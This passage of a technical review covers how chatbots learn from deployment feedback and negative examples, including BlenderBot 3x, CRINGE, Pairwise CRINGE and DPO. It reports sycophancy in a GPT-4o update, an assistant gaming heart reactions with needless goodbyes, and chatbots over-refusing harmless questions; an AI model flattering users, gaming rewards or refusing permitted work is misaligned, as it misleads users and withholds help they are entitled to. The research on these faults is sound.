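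Xu and colleagues also did not test rival methods, such as training a 175-billion-parameter model on the positive examples alone, or using unlikelihood, DIRECTOR or reinforcement learning on the same data. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama, a newer Meta model, on BlenderBot 3's original tasks, but not on the deployment conversations. The better version reached only 75.8%, possibly because Llama had seen less dialogue in its initial training. The BlenderBot 3x experiment is good evidence that a deployed chatbot can improve by training on its own labelled conversations, but much weaker evidence that CRINGE is the best way to do it.

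### The live test

Xu and colleagues also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website and compared users' ratings of the old and new models over 957 conversations. The share of replies with a thumbs up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share with a thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Among rated replies, the positive share rose from 57% to 71%.

The increase in thumbs up is probably real. If each model had half the conversations and wrote about 12 replies in each (the bot's average in the earlier data), users gave the old model around 120 thumbs up and the new one around 200. On the same assumptions, thumbs down fell from about 95 to 80, which could easily be chance. A few enthusiastic users can also shift such small totals.

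Users and annotators again disagreed, this time about nonsense and repetition. Annotators found less of both in the new model, while users reported slightly more. The share of replies that users marked as nonsensical rose from 0.38% to 0.52%, which is perhaps an increase from 22 replies to 30. Both groups found that the new model was off topic or inappropriate less often.

### User feedback in later work

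The same conversations also contain feedback that users give without clicking, such as the length of their next message. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a reply, then used them to choose the best of 20 candidate replies from the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Choosing replies likely to get an answer of at least 20 words worked best. Human judges preferred these replies to the original model's 12 percentage points more often than the reverse.

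The choice of signal affected how often the bot gave controversial replies. Choosing replies likely to get *any* answer raised their share from 17% to 24.5%, probably because provocation keeps people talking. Choosing replies likely to get a long enough and joyful answer lowered the share from 17% to 8.5%, and the bot still won by 9.5 points. Pang and colleagues mentioned CRINGE and DPO as possible next steps but did not try them.

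By 2025, Meta was using reactions from a much larger product in reinforcement learning. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, cite BlenderBot 3x as a precedent. They trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI assistant's replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. Unlike Xu's team, they treated a missing reaction as a negative label. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts.

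Han and colleagues then added this reward to existing ones for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them, and the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times the weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The assistant also began saying goodbye needlessly, because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

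OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more public failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and down. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. It concluded that the update's several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. Tests with a small group of users had looked good, so a live test like the one for BlenderBot 3x would not necessarily catch this sycophancy.

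A more recent Meta project relies mainly on paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict users' thumbs up but judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, because users tended to click thumbs up on a final answer rather than on a useful clarifying question, or during friendly goodbyes. They used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies, and then trained the chat model to imitate the best ones. This is close to the method in the "only good replies" row of the BlenderBot 3x comparison.

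The twelfth version also showed why a high reward-model score needs to be checked against other measures. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest rate after launch, but a measure of chatbot use fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher in only 43.7% of comparisons, and the team now treats such a disagreement as a warning. The comparison of 3-billion-parameter models did not include a second reward model.

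For reinforcement learning, the CharacterFlywheel team first used a version of DPO that trains on newly generated replies. They switched to GRPO after a live test showed a 1.5% gain in how widely people used the chatbot. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares the scores of several replies to the same prompt.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used users' follow-up messages as feedback instead of clicks. They found that just over a quarter of user messages in a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations were repeat attempts with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Such messages are far more common than a thumbs down was on BlenderBot 3, and they often indicate what a better reply would contain. The model rewrites its reply using the feedback and is then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. This worked better than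 only imitating the rewrites, so the rejected replies were useful here. Unlike in BlenderBot 3x, each bad reply was paired with a better one to the same message. They also found that filtering out low-quality pairs was essential.

A written follow-up can also help identify which tokens in a bad reply to penalise, whereas CRINGE penalises them all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, run the model twice over its original reply, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Training lowers the probability of tokens that become less likely in the second run and raises the probability of those that become more likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The penalty falls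 mainly on the words after "YES". With CRINGE, a thumbs down would penalise "YES" as well.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations, without ratings or a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on all five of their tests; for example, its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on a general test of chat quality, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

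## BlenderBot 3x: saying what not to say, and what to say instead

The BlenderBot 3 conversations also supplied the data for a separate safety experiment. On the public website, a safety classifier checked every reply and replaced any that looked unsafe with a stock message. Xu and colleagues wanted the chatbot itself to give safe replies, so that the classifier would rarely need to replace them.

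Xu and colleagues started with the 3-billion-parameter model trained on good and bad replies in one round of CRINGE. That training had raised its reward-model score but not made it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original model. They suggest that the reward model reflected many qualities besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled good were unsafe.

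### The test conversations

The test covered four levels of adversarial conversation. The original safety classifier had flagged no messages at level 0, at least 1% at levels 1 and 2, and at least 5% at level 3. The reward model had labelled BlenderBot 3's original replies good at levels 0 and 1 and bad at levels 2 and 3.

All the safety scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 replies per level. If so, the gap between 59.8% and 64.2% is 22 replies and could be due to chance.

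An updated safety classifier graded the replies. It was trained partly on annotated messages from the deployment, and its F1 for detecting unsafe messages of that kind was 98.4, compared with 51.4 for the original classifier. (F1 here balances missed unsafe messages against false alarms.) But on messages that crowd workers had written to fool a classifier, its F1 was 78.7, compared with 86.2 for the original. The updated classifier also selected the unsafe replies for training, so this experiment has the same main weakness as the earlier one on toxic prompts, which is that an unsafe reply counts as safe if the classifier misses it.

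### The training pairs

Suppose a user wrote that everyone in Toronto is an idiot, and the bot replied, "They really are the worst." Each recipe adds different training data.

| Recipe | Conversation | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe negatives | The insult | "They really are the worst." | Negative |
| One fixed reply | The insult | "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" | Positive |
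| Varied replies | The insult | "Talking about Toronto in this context seems to be a sensitive subject", then an offer to change it | Positive |
| Varied replies, both ways | The insult | The same reply about Toronto | Positive |
| | A question about what to see in Toronto | The same reply about Toronto | Negative |

The fixed reply follows a method from the 2020 paper *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. For the varied replies, a program takes a name or topic from the last message and inserts it into one of several templates. All the models kept their earlier training data. The table gives the results as percentages.

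| Data added | Reward-model score | F1 | Safe at level 0 | Safe at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 17.48 | 97.8 | 59.8 |
| Unsafe negatives | 71.3 | 12.27 | 98.0 | 64.8 |
| One fixed reply | 39.7 | 13.82 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Varied replies | 87.7 | 15.59 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Varied replies, both ways | 90.4 | 17.18 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Varied replies, both ways, and unsafe negatives | 88.8 | 17.35 | 100 | 99.8 |

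### Why unsafe negatives failed on their own

Adding only unsafe negatives lowered the reward-model score by 19 points, and the gain in safety could be due to chance. The model's F1 of 12.27 is the lowest in the table, even lower than that of the model trained to repeat one sentence. Xu and colleagues found the model often wrote incoherent messages. They suggest it had too few examples of good replies on sensitive subjects, because the CRINGE loss penalises a bad reply without supplying a better one.

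CRINGE samples a positive token at each position of a bad reply, but this token replaces only a single word and has to follow the reply's earlier words. After "They really are the", for example, the loss might favour "best" or "dumbest" over "worst". It never shows the model a whole reply that politely changes the subject.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for this explanation. It includes the same unsafe negatives, but now the model also has safe replies to imitate in those conversations. The reward-model score falls by 1.6 points instead of 19. (The gain in safety from adding the negatives is about one reply in 500, so they may not have been worth including.)

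The explanation also fits the original experiment on toxic prompts, where one round of CRINGE made the chatbot much safer without lowering F1. Its datasets contained many safe messages to use as positive examples, including some from hostile conversations. However, Xu and colleagues tuned the weight of the CRINGE term only as far as their computing resources allowed, and a smaller weight might have done less damage.

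### Penalising needless refusals

The fixed reply made the model safe but much less useful. If the reward model rejected every copy of that reply and rated the other replies as highly as before, a score of 39.7% would mean that the model used the fixed reply to change the subject about 56% of the time, even though annotators had judged only about 1% of the bot's original replies inappropriate. The safety score doesn't reflect this loss of usefulness, since a model that always gave the fixed reply would presumably score 100%.

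Varying the reply brought the reward-model score back to 87.7%, but F1 was still almost 2 points lower than before. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model was still overusing the safe replies. The reward model may have given higher scores to refusals that named the topic.

Using the same replies as CRINGE negatives in harmless conversations restored the reward-model score to 90.4% and recovered most of the lost F1, without reducing safety. CRINGE assumes that the model's other top predictions are better than the one it penalises, and it works better here because that assumption holds. When someone asks what to see in Toronto, the model's alternatives to "Talking" are words such as "The" or "I", which can begin good answers. The model was also trained on many approved replies to ordinary questions. After an insult, its other top predictions may be just as bad as the penalised one.

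Researchers now call this problem over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that resembles a violent one. Such questions are harder than most ordinary chat in the BlenderBot data, and the 2023 experiment did not test them separately.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) builds its harmless training examples from the phrases that set off refusals. In a test on Llama 2, this led to far fewer needless refusals than using general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The idea resembles the pair of Toronto examples, where the same topic appears in one conversation that calls for a refusal and one that does not.

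Correct examples don't always solve the problem. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined the updates that each kind of training example produces. Updates from harmful requests were similar to one another, so they added up. They were also more similar to updates that would teach the model to refuse a harmless but risky-sounding question than to updates that would teach it to answer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can therefore make it more likely to refuse harmless ones too.

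To counter this, Chen and colleagues remove the shared component from the updates for harmless questions and train the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. They note that standard safety training pairs a harmless question only with its helpful answer, so the refusal never appears in the loss. The BlenderBot recipe includes the refusal as a negative example. Xu and colleagues did not compare CRINGE with unlikelihood for this purpose, so another penalty might have worked as well.

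### When negatives are enough

Even the "unsafe negatives" model trained on good replies to other conversations. Removing positive examples altogether can be worse. When Zhang and colleagues penalised the marked tokens in T5's output without also using cross-entropy on the unmarked ones, the model produced only disfluent text after a few training steps. This happened even though their labels applied to individual tokens, making them more precise than the whole-reply labels in the BlenderBot experiment.

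In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model safer using only harmful replies as human-labelled data. Lowering the probability of those replies only reduced the model's harmfulness score from 1.36 to 1.21 (lower is better). A DPO-style loss that used only the harmful replies reduced it to −0.91. The score fell to −4.27 when the loss also contrasted each harmful reply with 11 replies the model had generated itself.

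Those generated replies gave the model whole answers to learn from, which CRINGE's single tokens do not. The replies also had to be reasonably good. Duan and colleagues generated them by prompting the model with various instructions, including moral ones, and without these instructions the harmfulness score was 1.09. Although people had labelled only negative examples, the training still depended on positive ones. Even the full method made the model somewhat less helpful than the original Alpaca.

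Negative examples help more when the model only has to choose between answers. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a language model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To choose from a list, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was 60% before training, 66% with the first copy alone and 81% with both.

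Replacing the first copy with the untrained model worked almost as well, so positive examples were hardly necessary. But the test supplied the alternatives, so the model didn't have to find something else to say, as BlenderBot did after an insult. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that their two-part model can't easily generate text.

The subtraction is essential because the second copy learns to imitate wrong answers through ordinary cross-entropy. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code with warnings not to use it, but without a subtraction step. The models then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. A warning in the text does not make an example negative if the loss still rewards the model for predicting it.

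The strongest case for training on negative examples alone comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had models attempt 7,500 problems, checked the answers automatically and penalised only the wrong attempts. Qwen3-4B, with its "thinking" mode turned off, then solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first try. When trained with GRPO, which also rewards correct attempts, it solved 93.9%. Rewarding only the correct attempts did not improve this model.

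Several differences from the BlenderBot experiment help explain this success. The model could already solve most of these problems in its thinking mode, so its alternatives to a wrong step were often right. The wrong attempts came from the model being trained, whereas most of the BlenderBot replies came from the 175-billion-parameter version rather than the small model that learned from them. Checking a final answer automatically is also more reliable than using a classifier to detect offensive text.

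The loss is also gentler. The version Zhu and colleagues analyse is linear in the token's probability, like the penalty in *RIFT*, so it barely changes the probabilities of predictable, correct words in a wrong solution. Success with this loss therefore doesn't imply that CRINGE would work without positive examples.

Penalties can also move a model in a consistent direction without any positive examples. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models to forget certain answers, using a penalty that weakens as an answer becomes less likely. Throughout training, the updates favoured the replies that the finished model gave. This consistency doesn't mean that the replies were good, because they were whatever the model ended up saying.

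Negative examples can play a different role when training includes other terms. Wang and colleagues found that in PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly pushed the model away from its final replies, which may keep it from settling on one answer too early.

### Avoiding an answer and finding another

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models drop an answer when "not" is added to a question, and what they say instead. For example, any city other than Madrid is a suitable answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their answer to the question without "not" in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct.

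Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B on such questions in several ways. The second column below gives the share of changed answers that were of the right type, such as a city. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one for each type. All figures are rounded percentages.

| Training | Changed the answer | Right type of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 | 91 |
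| Unlikelihood | 100 | 54 | 75 |
| Cross-entropy on a chosen answer | 97 | 100 | 8 |
| DPO | 100 | 43 | 74 |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 97 | 100 | 87 |

Unlikelihood training almost always removed "Madrid", but nearly half of the replacements were the wrong type of answer. The damage barely spread beyond these answers, since the model's average on four general tests fell by only 0.1 points. It was also milder than the incoherence in the BlenderBot experiment, perhaps because the answers were short and the penalty applied to a specific mistake.

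Cross-entropy had the same side effect as BlenderBot's fixed safe reply. The model learned a few acceptable answers and used them nearly everywhere. Yoon and colleagues' method avoids this by training on a probability for every possible next token. It measures how the word "not" already shifts the model's predictions and amplifies that shift until another answer is clearly more likely.

The DPO result suggests that showing a model a better answer is not always enough. DPO trains on both a preferred and a rejected answer, yet it produced the right type of answer even less often than unlikelihood did. Its loss rewards a wider gap between the two answers, and that gap can grow while both become less likely and other answers become more likely.

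## The pairwise loss and its test on repetitive text

Like DPO, Pairwise CRINGE rewards a wider gap between two responses, but it also has a cross-entropy term that directly raises the probability of the preferred one. Xu and colleagues developed it because preference pairs don't contain the "good" and "bad" labels that Binary CRINGE needs. Suppose an annotator is comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia and prefers "Canberra, which was built for the purpose" to plain "Canberra". Both answers are correct, but if the second is labelled bad, CRINGE makes the token "Canberra" less likely while cross-entropy on the first answer makes it more likely. If the annotator prefers "Sydney" to an insult in another pair, labelling "Sydney" good trains the model to give a wrong answer.

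Binary CRINGE also treats the two responses separately. It keeps training on a pair even if the model already gives the preferred response a much higher probability than the rejected one. The pairwise version weights each pair by comparing these two probabilities.

### The margin and the gate

The pairwise loss uses the same margin as DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ minus that of the rejected response $y_l$, written here as $M$. At $M = 0$ the model finds the two responses equally likely, and at $M = 3$ the preferred one is about 20 times as likely. A negative margin means that the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. A sigmoid turns the margin into a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the whole Binary CRINGE loss for the pair:

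$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Pair} = g\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{CE}(y_w) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Cr}(y_l)\big).$$

The bias $b$ is the margin at which the gate is half open. The temperature $\tau$ controls how gradually the gate closes, with its value falling from 0.88 to 0.12 as the margin grows by $4\tau$. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, which Xu and colleagues used in one experiment, the gate is 0.88 at $M = -30$, 0.27 at $M = 0$ and 0.02 at $M = 30$. Because $b$ is negative, the gate is already more than half closed when the model finds the two responses in a pair equally likely, and the pairs that the model ranks wrongly count most.

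Xu and colleagues also tried a hard margin, which replaces the sigmoid with a multiplier on the pair's loss that is 1 if $M \le b$ and 0 otherwise.

This sketch implements the soft version for one pair. It reuses the `cringe` function given earlier for a single negative token, and `token_logprobs` looks up the log-probability of each token in a response.

```python
def pairwise_cringe(logits_w, y_w, logits_l, y_l, alpha, k, b, tau):
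    lp_w = token_logprobs(logits_w, y_w)
    lp_l = token_logprobs(logits_l, y_l)
    margin = lp_w.sum() - lp_l.sum()
    gate = torch.sigmoid((b - margin) / tau)
    ce = -lp_w.sum()
    cr = sum(cringe(logits_l[t], y_l[t], k) for t in range(len(y_l)))
    return gate * (ce + alpha * cr)
```

The gate solves only part of the labelling problem. It limits the penalty on a decent rejected response, because training on the pair fades once the margin is wide enough. Until then, cross-entropy trains the model to imitate the preferred response, even if that response is "Sydney". Where people have given good/bad labels as well as preferences, Xu and colleagues suggest using the binary loss for the labels and the pairwise loss for the pairs in the same training run.

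### Two routes for the gradient

The gate depends on the model's own probabilities, so the model can reduce the loss either by improving the terms inside the brackets or by closing the gate. If $\mathcal{L}_{in}$ stands for the bracketed sum, the product rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{Pair} = g\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{in} + \mathcal{L}_{in}\,\nabla g.$$

The derivative of a sigmoid is $g(1-g)$, and the margin enters it with a factor of $-1/\tau$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, in the direction

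$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{Pair} = -g\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{in} + \frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}_{in}\,\nabla M.$$

The first term is ordinary token-by-token Binary CRINGE training, scaled down by the gate. The second term works on whole sequences. It raises the margin by making the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely, with equal weight on each.

To see how the two combine, suppose the preferred response has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −60, so its cross-entropy loss is 60. Xu and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.005 or 0.01 in their instruction-following experiments, so the CRINGE term adds little and $\mathcal{L}_{in}$ is about 60. The last two columns give the weights on the gradients of the two log-probabilities, leaving out the CRINGE term.

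| Margin | Gate | Weight raising the preferred response | Weight lowering the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The gate $g$ alone is a misleading measure of how much a pair counts. It is less than a third as large at $M = 0$ as at $M = -30$, yet the preferred response has almost the same weight in both rows. This is because $g(1-g)$ is largest at $g = 1/2$ and falls towards zero as $g$ approaches 0 or 1. The loss mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred response when a pair is badly misranked, and mostly pushes the two responses apart when the pair is nearer a tie.

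With these settings, the CRINGE term has very little effect. For a rejected token with a probability of 0.4 and a margin of 0, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's logit is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the sequence-level term lowers the logit by $0.6 \times 1.18 = 0.71$. The CRINGE term lowers it by at most $g\alpha$, which is 0.0027 for $\alpha = 0.01$. Binary CRINGE has no sequence-level term, so at the same $\alpha$ it barely penalises rejected responses. Any advantage of the pairwise loss in such a comparison may therefore come mostly from the gradient through the gate, which resembles DPO's, rather than from the contrast with a sampled positive token.

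The two routes also affect different tokens. CRINGE pushes hardest on tokens that are likely under the model, including harmless ones such as "of" after "a lot". The sequence-level push is proportional to $1-p$, so it is weakest on those tokens and strongest on tokens that are already unlikely. If both responses begin with the same words, as the two Canberra answers do, the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the margin, so the sequence-level term does not push on them.

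Pushing hardest on unlikely tokens can create a feedback loop, which Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*. As a rejected token's probability $p$ falls, $1-p$ grows, and the next push is stronger. A loss that only minimised the log-probability of rejected responses would therefore quickly ruin the model. DPO and its relatives avoid this by multiplying the push by a factor that shrinks as the gap widens. In Pairwise CRINGE, that factor is $g(1-g)\mathcal{L}_{in}/\tau$.

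The hard margin has no such push, because a switch has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold. It therefore reduces to Binary CRINGE on the pairs below the threshold. Xu and colleagues suspect that the missing gradient is why the hard version did worse in their instruction-following test.

### DPO's gate has a different bias for each pair

DPO's gradient contains almost the same gate. In the notation used here, it raises the margin with weight

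$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{ref}} - M)\big),$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is again the reference model's margin. Setting $\tau = 1/\beta$ and $b = m_{\text{ref}}$ turns the sigmoid into the Pairwise CRINGE gate. A $\beta$ of 0.1, which Mao and colleagues treat as the usual choice, corresponds to a $\tau$ of 10. So DPO in effect gives every pair its own bias, which it gets by running both responses through a second copy of the model. Pairwise CRINGE uses one bias for all pairs and needs no second copy.

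This changes which pairs count at the start of training. In DPO the model begins as a copy of the reference model, so every gate starts half open, whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly. In Pairwise CRINGE the gates start wide open for pairs the model gets badly wrong and nearly closed for pairs it already gets right. That seems a sensible use of training time, as long as the margin measures how well the model ranks a pair.

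Length interferes with that measurement because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If tokens average a log-probability of −1, and the preferred response has 80 tokens and the rejected one 50, the margin is −30 and the gate is 0.88. If the shorter response is preferred instead, the margin is 30 and the gate is 0.02. The model would then learn mainly from pairs in which the longer response was preferred, which could teach it to write longer answers. DPO largely avoids this at the start of training, because $m_{\text{ref}}$ contains the same length effect and cancels it.

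In DPO, the reference model also discourages the trained model from drifting from its starting point, as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pairwise CRINGE uses neither a reference model nor a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues reported that it performed well without a penalty and showed no signs of degradation, though they said adding one might help in some settings.

The two tests of Pairwise CRINGE covered repetition and general instruction following, but drift can show up on other tasks. Mao and colleagues compared several preference methods, including SimPO, which has no reference model and averages log-probabilities per token. After training on general preference data, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.5% to 56.6% with SimPO and to 70.5% with DPO. Mistral 7B's fell from 42.7% to 33.7% with SimPO and hardly changed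 with DPO. Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected by either. SimPO differs from DPO in more than the reference model, and it lacks Pairwise CRINGE's cross-entropy term, so these results are only a reason to check Pairwise CRINGE for similar losses. Nobody seems to have done so.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The paper's equation computes the margin from each response's total log-probability, summed over its tokens, but its printed code divides that sum by the number of tokens. The difference is large because $b$ and $\tau$ are in the same units as the margin. In the table, both responses have 60 tokens, the preferred one has a log-probability of −60, and $b$ and $\tau$ are −10 and 10 as before.

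| Log-probability of the rejected response | Summed margin | Gate | Averaged margin | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −30 | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| −60 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −90 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

With averaging, the gate hardly responds to the margin, so it would multiply every pair's loss by roughly the same number. The AdamW optimiser that Xu and colleagues used largely cancels a constant factor, because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. The sequence-level push would also shrink by a factor of 60, because averaging divides the gradient of the margin by the length. Pairwise CRINGE would then be little more than ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Averaging removes the bias towards longer responses, but the gate then needs a much smaller $\tau$ to work.

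The experiments probably used sums. In one first-round run, the hard-margin version had $b = -10$, so it trained only on pairs with a margin of −10 or less. With averaging, the preferred response's tokens would have had to be about 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one's, by geometric mean. Hardly any pairs would have qualified, so the model would have learned almost nothing, but it improved a great deal.

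The printed code also seems to be an outline rather than the program that ran. It uses one set of logits for both responses, although the logits at each position depend on the words before it. With several pairs in a batch, the code would apply each pair's gate to the losses of all the others. It is better to reimplement the method from the equations and choose $b$ and $\tau$ to suit the scale of the margin.

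### Training GPT-2 to stop repeating itself

Xu and colleagues first tested the loss on repetition, the fault that unlikelihood training was invented to fix. They took the task from the DIRECTOR paper by Arora and colleagues. A program can count repeated phrases exactly, so the labels don't depend on a classifier that might be wrong.

The model was GPT-2 Medium, an old and small model even in 2023, fine-tuned on web text to predict the next sentence. The researchers built each preference pair from two continuations of the same text:

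1. The rejected one came from greedy decoding, which tends to produce loops. They kept the pair only if this continuation contained a repeated 3-gram, meaning a sequence of three tokens that had already appeared in the continuation or in the text before it.
2. The preferred one came from beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once and looks for a probable sequence overall. The program blocked any candidate that repeated a 3-gram.

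This produced 49,285 pairs. They trained models with Binary CRINGE, Pairwise CRINGE and DPO, then had each continue unseen text with greedy decoding and no blocking of repeats. The table shows the average number of repeated 3-grams per continuation and the word overlap (F1) with the human text.

| Text | Repeated 3-grams | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium before preference training | 15.21 | 11.65 |
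| Binary CRINGE, one round | 1.18 | 11.25 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, one round | 1.39 | 12.36 |

Both losses removed more than 90% of the repeats in a single round. Binary CRINGE removed slightly more, but its F1 fell below the untreated model's, while Pairwise CRINGE's F1 rose by 0.7 points.

A second round raised F1 for both Binary and Pairwise CRINGE. In the final comparison, DPO and Pairwise CRINGE had about as many repeats as human text, and Binary CRINGE had slightly more. Pairwise CRINGE had the highest F1, narrowly ahead of DPO and well ahead of Binary CRINGE, which still did no better than the original model. It isn't clear whether DPO also had a second round. If it didn't, DPO did well to nearly match two rounds of Pairwise CRINGE.

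The gate may explain why the pairwise version kept more of the text's quality. A rejected continuation can be good apart from one repeated phrase, and the rejection rule is stricter than human practice, since human continuations contain 0.89 repeats on average. Binary CRINGE keeps penalising such a continuation after the model has learned to prefer the other. But the pairwise loss also adds the sequence-level push, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A hard-margin run, which has the cut-off without the push, would have helped, but Xu and colleagues report none for this task.

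The higher F1 could also come simply from imitating the preferred continuations. Beam search produced them, so a model that imitates them may learn to write better text under greedy decoding, even without negative examples. Training a model on the preferred continuations alone would have tested this, but that comparison is missing, as it is in the toxicity experiment.

The task also suits methods that use good/bad labels. A continuation either repeats a phrase or it doesn't, so labelling one response good and the other bad reflects a distinction already in the data. The experiment shows that the pairwise loss can do better even on this task, but it doesn't test the cases Xu and colleagues designed the loss for, such as the two Canberra answers.

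### When the preferred response also loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for the DPO problem noted earlier, in which the margin widens even though the preferred response becomes less likely. In one experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

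The damage can make a model less safe in practice. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs of its own replies to make it refuse unsafe requests more often. Its refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so penalising one refusal also made others less likely, and some of the lost probability went to replies that complied.

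Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how DPO training on general preference data changed the log-probabilities of responses in a small model, Pythia-410M. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.4 on average, but also lowered that of preferred responses by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell even more, an instance of the squeezing effect described earlier.

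The problem persists. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants. But it isn't always harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where the probability often shifts to responses that are just as good.

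#### Does the cross-entropy term prevent it?

Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred response is a standard remedy. In the refusal experiment, it stopped the refusal rate from falling, but the rate rose more when training used only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses. Pairwise CRINGE has included such a term from the start, so it should be less prone to the problem than DPO.

How much less depends on the weights in the earlier table. For a small training step on one pair, the change in the preferred response's log-probability depends on how far the gradients of the two responses overlap. If $u$ and $v$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$, DPO makes the preferred response less likely when

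$$\frac{u \cdot v}{u \cdot u} > 1.$$

This happens when the responses are similar in the model's internal representation and the rejected one has the larger gradient, for instance because it is longer. The similarity score that Razin and colleagues derived has the same form, with the model's hidden states in place of gradients. For Pairwise CRINGE, ignoring the small CRINGE term, the threshold is the ratio of the two weights:

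$$1 + \frac{\tau}{(1-g)\,\mathcal{L}_{in}}.$$

In the 60-token example, this threshold is 2.40 at a margin of −30, 1.23 at 0 and 1.17 at 30. The cross-entropy term therefore protects well against displacement while the model ranks a pair badly, but not much once it ranks the pair correctly. Longer responses weaken the protection because they have a larger $\mathcal{L}_{in}$. A smaller $\tau$ also weakens it. If the margin is an average, the threshold at a margin of 0 is about 15 and displacement should be rare.

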